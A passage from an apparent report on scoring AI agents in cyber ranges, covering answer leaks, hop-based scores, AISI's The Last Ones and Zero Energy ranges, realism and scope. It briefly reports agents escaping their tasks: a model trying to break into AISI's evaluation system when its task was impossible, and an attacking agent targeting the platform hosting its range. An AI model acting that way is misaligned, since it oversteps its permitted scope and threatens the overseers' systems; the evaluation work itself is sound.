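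On a range, a program could do part of the audit by tracing each address and credential back to where it first appeared in the transcript. If an agent uses the ops password before opening the file on F, it either guessed the password or got it from somewhere else. Statistical tests for memorisation can't do this because, as *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out, they assess a whole benchmark rather than individual solutions. Tracing can't catch a model that remembers the route from training but still opens every file in the right order, because its transcript will look like that of a model that found the route itself.

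An audit will also flag agents that found a legitimate route the designer had missed. A person has to decide whether the agent stayed within the rules and used only what an intruder could have found. If it did, the success should count, and the designer should correct the map.

CAISI suggests discarding runs in which the agent used a leak if they are rare, and automatically scoring them as failures if they are common. Scoring a run as a failure is appropriate if the agent broke a stated rule, but it may understate what the agent could have done without the leak. Closing the leak and running the agent again gives a better answer, but the new run can take many hours on a long range.

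Some of the most persistent attempts happen when the agent has no legitimate way to succeed. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that it was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert but did no damage. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent that could not get into its intended targets targeted the platform hosting the range instead. Testing the planted route before each series of runs therefore also helps protect the test equipment, because an agent with a working route has less reason to look for another way out.

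## Scoring progress through a network

Once a run counts, an evaluator has to decide how much credit to give it. Suppose two agents fail to reach D on the example network. One never leaves W. The other gets onto F and then J, reads the dba credential, and runs out of budget one login short of the objective. Both runs count equally as failures under end-to-end success, the share of runs that reach the final objective.

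Partial scores can distinguish between them. A milestone score credits each item on a list that the designer wrote in advance. If the list is the five moves in the worked example, the agent on J scores 80%. A hop score counts only moves to the next machine on the route, so the same agent scores 67%, for two hops out of three. The hop score tracks network position more closely, because each hop changes which services the agent can reach. The milestone score shows more precisely where a run stopped, such as whether an agent stuck on F had found the ops credential.

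### Hop-k success and conditional completion

RangeBench scores its runs by hops. Each route has three vulnerable machines, and Jiang and colleagues count the capture of the entry machine as the first hop. Suppose there are N runs and N_k of them complete the first k hops in order. On a route with m hops, the scores are:

- Hop-k success = N_k / N
- End-to-end success = N_m / N
- Conditional completion = N_m / N_1, the share of runs that finish among those that completed the first hop
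- Chain progress = the average share of the route that a run completes

Chain progress is also the average of the hop-k rates, because a run that completes two hops adds one to both N_1 and N_2.

With the fullest briefing, Kimi K3 completed at least one hop in 73.8% of its runs, at least two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. Its conditional completion is 55.7 / 73.8, or 75.5%, and its chain progress is about 64.6%. The table gives these measures for all four models. The two-hop rates for the other three are approximate because they are calculated from the chain progress that Jiang and colleagues report.

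| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Conditional completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Depending on the model, 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that captured the entry machine failed to finish. Jiang and colleagues call this a sustained-compromise gap that accumulates with depth. It accumulates only because each further hop is another chance to fail. Kimi K3 completed the second hop in 87% of the runs that had completed the first, and the third in 87% of those that had completed the second. The two rates were about 79% and 83% for GLM-5.2, 77% and 81% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 70% and 76% for GPT-5.6 Luna. All four models failed more often at the entry machine than at either later hop,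 so there is no sign in these figures that agents lose their way as the route gets longer.

They don't rule it out either, because the runs that get past the entry machine probably include a disproportionate share of small networks and easy routes, which would make the later hops look easier than they are. The same selection affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Luna captured the entry machine in fewer than half its runs, and if those were mostly on easier ranges, its 53.0% overstates how well it does relative to Kimi K3. A fairer comparison would use only the ranges where both models completed the first hop.

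### What a failed later hop says about position

An agent that finishes a run has acted from at least two captured machines, which is some evidence that it used what each machine could reach. The evidence is limited because the routes don't branch and the most detailed briefing named the targets.

Any failed hop could reflect poor tracking or poor technique. A later hop may also fail because the agent spent most of its hour on the earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues say they would need standardised footholds, which they did not test, to separate the effect of harder attacks from that of difficulty keeping track over a long run.

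On the example network, such a test could start one group of agents on J as ops, with the same credentials and discoveries as agents that reached J on their own. If the two groups reach D equally often, the last part of the route probably stops them. If the agents placed on J do better, the long transcript or the spent budget is holding the others back. Giving the placed agents only the budget the others had left when they reached J would separate those two explanations.

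### Enlarging the network

All four models' success rates were 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points lower on the largest networks (about 50 visible machines) than on the smallest (about 7). That drop is about a sixth of Kimi K3's success rate on the smallest networks but a third of GPT-5.6 Luna's, because Luna's rate there was lower.

Jiang and colleagues' 95% bounds for these drops all include zero. Kimi K3's run from a fall of 26.6 points to a rise of 5.4. A real drop is still likely, because the method is deliberately conservative and all four models did worse with each increase in size.

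The added machines may have distracted the agents, but the agents may also have run out of time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median run took 35.7 minutes on the smallest networks and 63.7 on the largest. These times include some delays that don't count towards the one-hour limit, but many of the longer runs probably ended close to the limit. Some of those agents may have been pursuing the right approach when time ran out. The time limit can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Luna's median run on the largest networks took only 35 minutes and its success rate fell by almost as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

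### The Last Ones

AISI's The Last Ones has one long route, unlike RangeBench, which has hundreds of short ones. Each model attempts the route several times. It has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 hosts, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

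A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or version, of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. AISI noted that capability can jump noticeably without a new model release. Evaluators should therefore record which checkpoint produced a score, because "Mythos Preview" alone could refer to either result.

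In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. Its developer was about to release its weights, the learned parameters that let others run the model themselves. According to NIST, Kimi K3 completed 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average. The previous most cyber-capable model with public weights, GLM-5.2, had averaged 11 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, and the two publicly released closed models with the most completions finished 6 and 7 of their 10 runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved the harder Zero Energy range in every completed run, so The Last Ones no longer marks the limit of what models can do.

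The average number of steps completed may be far from the result of any single run. If Mythos Preview's ten runs in April averaged 22 steps and three of them reached 32, the other seven averaged about 18. Kimi K3's nine unfinished runs averaged about 15. A reader needs the number of runs that ended at each step to tell whether those runs stopped at one difficult step or at many.

### How much ten runs can show

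Even if a model's true success rate stays the same, its count will vary from one set of ten runs to the next. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates and works better for small samples than the usual margin of error. For an observed rate p in n runs, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this gives a range from about 11% to 60%. The other results on The Last Ones are just as uncertain.

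| Model and month of report | Complete runs | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

The rise from 3 to 6 completed runs is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints had the same true success rate and completed nine of their 20 runs between them, their totals would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. AISI had better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because that checkpoint also completed a range that no model had completed before.

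Kimi K3's one success proves that it can complete the route, but its true success rate could be as low as 2%. AISI would need roughly 80 runs to narrow the interval around a 30% success rate to about ten points either way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 80 runs would cost about $6,800 in model use, plus the work of running the range.

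More runs would reduce the uncertainty about The Last Ones but wouldn't show how a model does on a different company's network. RangeBench is stronger on that point because it covers 287 routes, but each model attempted each range only once, so the benchmark can't show how much a model's results vary between attempts. Jiang and colleagues treat the four versions of a route as related rather than independent, which gives each overall success rate a conservative margin of eight points either way. Counting all 1,148 ranges as independent would have made the margin look half as wide.

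### Steps are not equal units

TechInformed describes the 32 steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential attack, with later ones requiring longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The early steps involve surveying the network and attacking a web service. Later ones include working out how an unfamiliar program operates, taking over the system that builds the company's software, and finally carrying data out. An average of 22 steps therefore doesn't mean that a model has done about two-thirds of the work.

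The effect on a score can be large. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes for each move on the example network except the login to J, which takes four hours because ops first needs an approval from another system. An agent that reads the ops credential and then stops has completed two of the five moves, or 40%, but only 20 of the 280 minutes of work, or about 7%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 40% would think the agent was much closer to finishing than it is.

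The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the work. Splitting move 1 into three steps (finding F, identifying its service and logging in) would raise the agent's score from 40% to 57% for the same actions.

AISI's charts mark larger stages as well as steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes nine named milestones on the chart for The Last Ones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. These milestones help show what an agent had achieved when it stopped, but like the steps, they don't all take equal effort.

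For a test of position, the fact that steps test different skills is a bigger problem than the fact that they take unequal effort. Analysing an unfamiliar program mainly tests technique, while carrying a credential to the one machine where it works also tests position. An average of 22 steps combines both kinds. A designer could label in advance which steps depend on position and report them separately. Even then, the agent can attempt the later ones only if it gets past the technical steps in between.

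### Budgets and rankings

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens, on average, than any other model AISI compared. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to reach step 16 on average. With a small enough token budget, GLM-5.2 would have ranked level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead of it.

AISI found that newer models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so a low token budget tends to hide their advantage. On its shorter, self-contained cyber tasks, AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, so the limit had caused its earlier failures on that task.

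The stall at step 11 is different because GLM-5.2 still had most of its tokens left. But AISI points out that you can't tell from the progress curves whether a model stalls because it can't perform a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

In the April chart, AISI averaged 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. A bend in the line at 10 million could therefore come from the change in the set of runs rather than the model's behaviour. Plotting only the runs that continued to 100 million tokens would avoid this, but would make the start of the line noisier.

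Equal token budgets also don't mean equal spending. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs. If a model succeeds with probability p in each independent run, its chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At Kimi K3's observed rate of 10%, seven runs would give about a 52% chance. Extra runs don't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step, so an evaluator can't apply this calculation to DeepSeek-V4-Pro without some evidence that it can finish.

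The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator estimating what a well-funded attacker could do should keep raising the limit until progress levels off. An evaluator testing whether an agent understands its position may learn more by limiting login attempts than by limiting tokens.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which operates machinery in a plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as having seven steps. The agent has to get through an ordinary office network before it can reach the industrial part.

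Mythos Preview could not complete the range in April because it got stuck in the office sections, so its skill at attacking industrial systems remained untested. For this reason, AISI warned against concluding that models were bad at such attacks, even though no other model had completed the range either. Recording the result as a failure at industrial attacks would give the model a low score for a skill that was not measured.

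Conditional completion is the share of runs that complete a part of the network among those that reach it. If no run reaches the industrial part, this share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the missing data is visible in a way it isn't in a total score.

In May, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, so it could handle both the office network and the industrial control system. Its industrial skill may not have improved since April, though, because the earlier checkpoint might also have finished if it had got through the office network. To compare their industrial skill, AISI would have to start both checkpoints from the same foothold at the edge of the control system.

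An agent that starts at the edge of the control system doesn't have to work out which office machine can contact that system, and a test of position is meant to measure whether it can. Full runs and runs from a later starting point therefore measure different skills, and an evaluator interested in both needs both kinds of run.

### Routes missing from the list

An ordered list of milestones measures progress only along the designer's route. If an agent guesses its way straight into D through a login page left open by accident, the run should count as an end-to-end success, but an ordered hop score gives it zero out of three.

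Jiang and colleagues define end-to-end success in two ways, which would score such a run differently. Their main description requires only that the verifier confirm the final objective, while their formula requires the agent to complete every objective in order. On their ranges the two should usually give the same result, because the network is meant to block any jump to a deeper layer. The results would differ if an agent found a shortcut, so an evaluator has to choose one definition before the runs begin.

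A router fault on Zero Energy let the models skip the external hosts, according to Help Net Security. A milestone list that began with those hosts would have shown no progress at the start of a successful attack.

AgentCyberRange (Liu et al.) gives credit for each captured machine regardless of order, so an agent that takes an unplanned route still gets credit for every machine it captures. But an agent can also earn a respectable score from easy machines near the entrance without getting deep into the network.

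An evaluator could instead measure how far the agent still has to go. In the example network, the shortest route from the start to D takes five moves. An agent that gets onto J is two moves away, whether it came through F or found an unplanned way in through X, and an agent that logs in to D is zero moves away. Capturing the decoy, X, doesn't improve the score because it doesn't shorten the planned route. This method needs an accurate map, so when an agent finds a new route, the designer has to add it and rescore the earlier runs. Otherwise, an agent that was one move from success by the new route would be scored as if it had barely started.

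Whichever rule the evaluator chooses, they can count a run in which the agent succeeded by guessing D's password as a success, but exclude it when estimating how well agents use their position.

### Similar totals on different networks

Even with a good scoring rule, averaging results across networks with different demands can hide differences in performance. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents with limited access to a system can keep it after their original credentials stop working and the machines restart. Most tasks involve one host, but in 65 the agent starts on one machine and has to establish lasting access on others that it can't contact directly, going through approved management systems or a chain of relays.

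GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19 of the 65 tasks and GLM-5.2 completed 18, but the two models had very different results on individual topologies.

| Topology | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control plane: the agent works through a central management system | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Relay chain: the agent works through a sequence of machines | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| All 65 tasks | 29.2% | 27.7% |

The percentages imply 40 control-plane tasks and 15 relay-chain tasks, which leaves 10 of other kinds. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall lead therefore depends on the mix of tasks. With only the two main types, in equal numbers, GLM-5.2 would have led by about 35% to 27%.

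The relay-chain result is more relevant to network position, since the agent has to carry access from one machine to the next in the right order. But GLM-5.2's advantage is only five tasks, seven against two, so chance could account for some of it. The tasks also require agents to handle credentials that expire or work only once, so an agent that knew exactly where to go could still fail by using a credential too late.

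Scoring only whether an agent acts on a first target can hide differences in how often it completes the task. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each acted on at least one target machine in 44 of the 65 tasks (67.7%). Of those 44 tasks, GLM-5.2 completed 18 (41%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 11 (25%).

Chen and colleagues also score each task on six levels, from writing a valid configuration to keeping access after a restart. As with hop-k success, an agent gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones. On the 203 single-host tasks, the largest drop came between writing a valid configuration and getting the operating system to accept it, and ranged from 11.8 to 22.7 points across combinations of model and harness. This drop points to a specific weakness in operating real systems, which a final score would not separate from other causes of failure.

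These percentages aren't comparable with RangeBench's, because Chen and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would score about 66% by that rule and 30% by RangeBench's.

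## How realistic the network is and what that changes

An agent's score also depends on what the designer left out of the network. In July 2026, AISI said that its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, all of which a well-defended company has. But adding realism doesn't always make a test harder. A range can run the same software as a real company but have no staff, and some of what is missing would have helped the attacker.

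### Six parts of realism

A designer can vary at least six parts of realism separately.

| Part | Effect of leaving it out | Bearing on network position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems and software | Usually easier | Strong for Windows domains, slight for security updates |
| Topology | Easier | Strong |
| Ordinary clutter | Easier without idle machines, harder without neglected ones | Moderate |
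| Users | Harder to find a way in, easier to go unnoticed | Moderate |
| Defences | Easier | Moderate |
| Consequences for being noticed | Easier | Strong |

The variety of operating systems that Ghanem wanted matters most when it includes a Windows domain, where the agent has to track an account's privileges on each machine. Missing security updates make a machine easier to break into, but they don't change what the agent can contact from it.

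An organisation's network now extends beyond its office firewall. Most organisations rely on cloud identity providers, which check logins over the internet, according to AISI remarks quoted by Help Net Security. If the accountancy firm moved its payroll to a cloud service, almost any machine with internet access could reach the login page, and the account an agent used would matter far more than the machine. A range without cloud services doesn't test whether an agent that has learned to look for the right machine would notice this change.

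Clutter can hinder or help an attacker. Idle machines waste an agent's time, and all four models on RangeBench did worse as Jiang and colleagues added more of them. But real offices also have clutter that an attacker can exploit, such as old servers that nobody updates and shared accounts whose passwords everyone knows. A tidy test network leaves out both the distractions and the opportunities. Clutter matters for testing whether an agent understands its position when it includes outdated information, such as a network diagram from before J moved behind X.

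An intruder can deceive staff and use credentials they leave on their machines. Staff also call the help desk when something looks wrong. Their activity changes the network while the agent is working, so a credential that was not on F in the morning may be there in the afternoon. An agent that checked F only in the morning would miss it.

Security software adds another reason a move can fail. On the example network, a login to J can fail because the agent is on the wrong machine or using the wrong account. If security software on F stops the agent's program, the agent may wrongly blame the firewall or the password and give up on a credential that works.

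How much a wrong guess harms an agent depends on what happens when defenders notice it. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each failed login and remove the agent when they do. An agent that fails 40 times while trying every combination has about a 13% chance of staying in the network, compared with about 90% for an agent that fails twice. Without any penalty, both could reach D, and the final score would not show which one knew where to use its credentials.

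The designer could add such a penalty to the five-machine network without simulating a realistic company, by disabling ops after three failed logins. That rule would probably improve a test of position more than replacing all five machines with faithful copies of office computers.

### Simple networks and realistic ones

It is easier to find out why an agent failed when the network is small. With five machines, an evaluator can change one firewall rule, run the agent fifty more times and attribute any clear difference in the results to that rule. On a large network with staff, updates and monitoring, a failed login could have many causes, and the next run may not reproduce it.

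Behaviour that testers can diagnose clearly on a small network may not occur elsewhere. Trying every login is sensible when there are few machines and no alarms. An agent that does so on the example network may be adapting well, and it might be more careful on the network of a company that could catch it.

Advisers such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have to tell companies how much risk current models pose to them, and an agent's success on five machines is weak evidence of that. Tests on a network with domains, layered defences and ordinary administrative arrangements give more direct evidence, because the agent has to overcome obstacles that those companies also have.

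Even a realistic range is only one network, so repeated runs on it provide little evidence about other companies' networks. With a complicated range, the designer also has more chances to make a mistake that changes the result, and rebuilding the range with one rule changed takes longer.

Evaluators can also test AI in a real organisation. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, is about testing frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. Evaluators can test defensive work on live systems if the owner consents, but an attacking agent could damage those systems or reach people outside the test, so they still need ranges for attacks.

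An evaluator could use both kinds of network together. They could first run an agent on a large, realistic range, find the move that decided whether it succeeded, and then rebuild that part of the network as two small ranges that differ in one rule. The first test would show what the agent can do under fairly realistic conditions, and the second would help explain why.

### Language-model defenders

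In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the researchers first ran an attacking agent on three tiers of increasingly realistic networks: PRO Labs, a set of practice networks; MHBench, on which Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo; and military-grade ranges from the company CYBER RANGES. They found that networks that don't react offer less resistance as models improve.

They then added defending agents, also based on language models, that can tighten the network's security, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. The researchers argue that this keeps the test difficult because attackers and defenders rely on the same underlying abilities and should improve together.

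A small specialised model called alias2-mini, which an organisation can run on its own computers, matched a frontier model's defensive results in several scenarios when given the same prompts. It also detected the attacker ten times faster, though only in one scenario, a complex company network. Early detection gives a defender more time to act, but it doesn't show that the defender would have stopped the attack. Some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the most realistic ranges.

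A test may be a poor way to track progress if its defenders improve along with the attackers. Attackers could become much more capable over the next year while their success rate stays at 40%. The evaluator can avoid this by running old and new attackers against one fixed version of the defender. A newer defender can serve as a separate, harder test.

Defenders also make it harder to judge what an agent understands. If a defender blocks the connection from F to J after the agent has found it, the agent's next attempt fails because its information is out of date, not because it misread the network. An evaluator could distinguish these two causes using a timed record of the defender's changes. The record should also show whether a route to D still existed, since the agent's task is impossible if the defender closes every route. The evaluator should check that the company's ordinary services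 still work, because otherwise the best defence would be to disconnect everything.

Liu and colleagues included defensive software or a simulated defender in some of their eight ranges. Their overall scores combine results from defended and undefended ranges, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% doesn't show how much the defences lowered its score. Measuring that would require testing the model on the same network with the defences on and off.

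Testers could make a similar comparison between an ordinary decoy and a honeypot, which is a decoy that alerts defenders when someone uses it. Logging in to X would waste a turn if X were an ordinary decoy, but could end the run if it were a honeypot. An agent that avoided X only after finding evidence that no one used it would show some understanding of the network, while one that avoided every unfamiliar machine might just be cautious.

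### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy as a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

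The NCSC reviewed the design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete route to the objective. The article relies on another outlet's summary.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. A forest is a group of one or more Windows domains under common administration, and control of one doesn't automatically give control of another. An agent therefore has to know which forest an account belongs to and which machines it can use the account on.

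The company's protections make it harder to get from an ordinary machine to an important account. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, which helps keep powerful credentials off ordinary PCs. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software on the machines (endpoint protection) blocks or reports suspicious activity. Staff use single sign-on, so one login opens several services.

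The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no domain credentials. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems by recovering the hash, or scrambled form, of the password for the domain's built-in Administrator account. According to Help Net Security, AISI gave the agent only this objective, which is even less than RangeBench's L0 briefing, which included an entry address.

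| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped one additional GPT-6 Astra run. Based on the Wilson interval, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 76%, and GPT-6 Astra's is probably at least 74%. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

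GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so all 12 of its runs would have failed under RangeBench's one-hour limit. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, which is within the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones.

AISI says the agents formed and tested hypotheses, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Constantin reports that AISI also says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

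### The router fault

The misconfigured router let the agent's machine pass as one inside the range. The agent could therefore skip the company's external hosts and contact protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that check logins for each domain. AISI's review had missed the fault, according to Diario TI.

The fault changed only one part of the agent's initial position:

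| | Intended start | Actual start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H: footholds | Kali machine | Kali machine |
| Q: domain credentials | None | None |
| R: reachable services | External hosts | External hosts, protected internal services and domain controllers |

AISI has described the fault in two ways. In the passage Mathur quotes, it says the models started from "a position of assumed compromise", which makes the extra access sound like part of the setup. In the passage Help Net Security quotes, the fault *allowed* the models to disguise where their connections came from, which suggests they had to discover and use it. If so, finding it was evidence that they investigated what they could reach. A real company could have a similar fault, so this was an unintended route rather than an answer leak.

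Either way, the result doesn't show that the models could have attacked Zero Energy from outside as AISI planned. The chance of doing so is roughly

P(success from outside) = P(getting inside) × P(success once inside)

The 23 successful runs are strong evidence that the models are likely to succeed from inside the network, where they started. They provide almost no evidence about how likely agents are to get through the external hosts first. If agents could do that only half the time, a model that always succeeded from inside would succeed in about half its runs from outside.

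An agent's chance of success once inside the network might also change if it first had to capture an external host. It would have used some of its budget, but it might also have found credentials there. The Astra models started without credentials, so in this respect their starting position was harder than in many assumed-breach tests.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failures are more informative, because it failed even though it did not have to get through the external hosts.

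AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models separately from starting points outside and inside the network. If a model succeeds from inside but not from outside, getting in is its main obstacle. AISI could add a third starting point, with an ordinary employee's account, to measure how much a single credential helps.

### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

AISI's other caveats don't all make the models look stronger than they are.

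| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the agent |
| --- | --- |
| No security team, incident response or human watching alerts | Easier |
| Some Windows protections for stored credentials switched off | Easier |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Easier |
| Small network and one narrow objective | Probably easier |
| No real users or neglected old systems | Probably harder overall |
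| No internet access | Harder |
| No human guidance, and possible gains from better supporting software or a larger budget | Harder |
| No cloud identity providers or managed services | Unclear |

AISI switched off the credential protections because they worked poorly when one virtual machine ran inside another. Simulating a whole network therefore made the individual machines less realistic.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off too, so the results don't describe the public versions of the models. The safeguards affect who could use this ability more than whether the models have it. Engadget reports that AISI thinks its results understate the models' abilities, but the test conditions still made this network easier to attack.

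In a companion post, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

These claims are consistent because Haigh's conclusion concerns only some companies. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. An agent that can defeat that network's protections can probably also defeat the weaker protections of a company where nobody is watching. This doesn't show that the agent would succeed against a company with weaker protections but a security team that reacts quickly, because Zero Energy had no such team.

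In half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, defenders would have had at least 15.4 hours to notice and stop the attack. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, according to Diario TI, but says this helps only if defenders respond in time. If defenders were added, the agent might also have to work more slowly to stay hidden.

### Whether removing the planted route removes the leaks

Zero Energy avoids many of the answer leaks that affect ranges with a planned solution. It has no planned route, so a designer can't accidentally reveal one in the prompt, leave its solution in a configuration file or put a single conspicuous password on an otherwise empty server. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up anyone else's work.

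Some shortcuts remain. The objective tells the agent that it needs the research domain's Administrator account, which rules out many possible destinations. A model may also know how companies usually arrange separate forests and guess where the important accounts are. If its training data was recent enough, it might recognise flaws that the missing security updates would have fixed. The router fault also shows that problems in the test environment can create a shortcut even if the designer planted none.

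The protection also weakens after the first success, because AISI's transcripts now contain routes to the objective that could leak. Changing the network would restore the protection but make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

An unplanned route may not require an agent to understand its network position, and a designer who doesn't know the routes can't check that each one does. The router fault let agents contact the domain controllers from their starting machine, so a single weakness in a research domain controller might have been enough, without any lateral movement.

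AISI's remark that the agents combined information from several systems suggests they didn't win that way. But an agent can learn from several machines without gaining footholds on them. The best evidence would be the sequence of machines and accounts in each successful run, and what each new foothold let the agent reach. Until someone examines those sequences, Zero Energy is stronger evidence of technical skill and independent problem-solving than of understanding network position.

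### Scoring a range without a map

When no one knows a route through the network, evaluators can't set hops or milestones in advance and use them to tell whether a failed agent was one move from success or never understood where it was. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI could not have ruled out that the network was secure against every attack available to the models.

The first success solves part of this problem by showing that a route exists, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are easier to interpret now than before the Astra runs. AISI could also use the 23 successful transcripts to draw an attack graph and measure how far GPT-5.6 Sol got along any of the routes. That measure would favour agents that work like the Astra models, because progress along a promising route that neither Astra model tried would not count.

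The two successful models can also be compared only on time and cost, because both succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took about 2.8 times as long as the other model's and cost about 2.6 times as much. But if the models found different routes, those figures partly reflect different tasks. An evaluator should group the runs by route before concluding that one model performs the same attack more efficiently.

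A single range of this kind is also likely to produce all successes or all failures. A set of targets of varying difficulty could show smaller improvements. Irregular built such a set in FrontierCyber, which gives models specific security objectives on real software and hardware. Irregular describes the task as zero-day discovery, the search for weaknesses that the product's maker doesn't yet know about, so nobody should have planted these weaknesses for the test.

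| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, but its results on FrontierCyber show that it had some ability to find unknown weaknesses. FrontierCyber also shows how hard it is to rate the difficulty of a problem without a planned solution. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance could explain some of this, but the labels may also not match what the models find difficult.

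FrontierCyber uses real products, so its systems and software are highly realistic. Its topology, users and defences may not be, and an agent may be able to find a flaw in one product without moving through a network. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which follows a planned attack tree, is closer to a test of whether agents understand their network position and can act on it. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

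The Elite result is ambiguous, as Zero Energy's was before anyone solved it. Both models may have lacked the skill, or some of the targets may have had no weakness that would let an attacker achieve the objective. Irregular could find out more by giving human experts the same targets and a generous budget, although their failure would not prove that the targets were secure.

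## Whether the agent can tell the range from a real network

The router fault on Zero Energy let agents reach protected parts of a simulated company, and a similar fault at the outer edge of a range can let them reach a real one. If someone left an internet connection open on F, the file server in the example network, the agent's reachable services would include every public website as well as J. The four-part state doesn't distinguish J from those websites, because it records which services the agent can contact but not which ones it is allowed to attack.

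An agent can map every subnet correctly and still not know where the exercise ends. Finding that boundary involves three questions: whether someone is testing the agent, whether a particular target is in scope (the agent has permission to attack it), and whether the target is real (someone outside the exercise owns it or relies on it).

| Target | Is this a test? | In scope? | Real? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
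| D, the simulated database server | Yes | Yes | No |
| A simulated supplier's server that the briefing excludes | Yes | No | No |
| A stranger's website that the agent reaches through a fault | Yes | No | Yes |
| A live server that its owner has lent to the exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A client's server in an ordinary paid security check | No | Yes | Yes |

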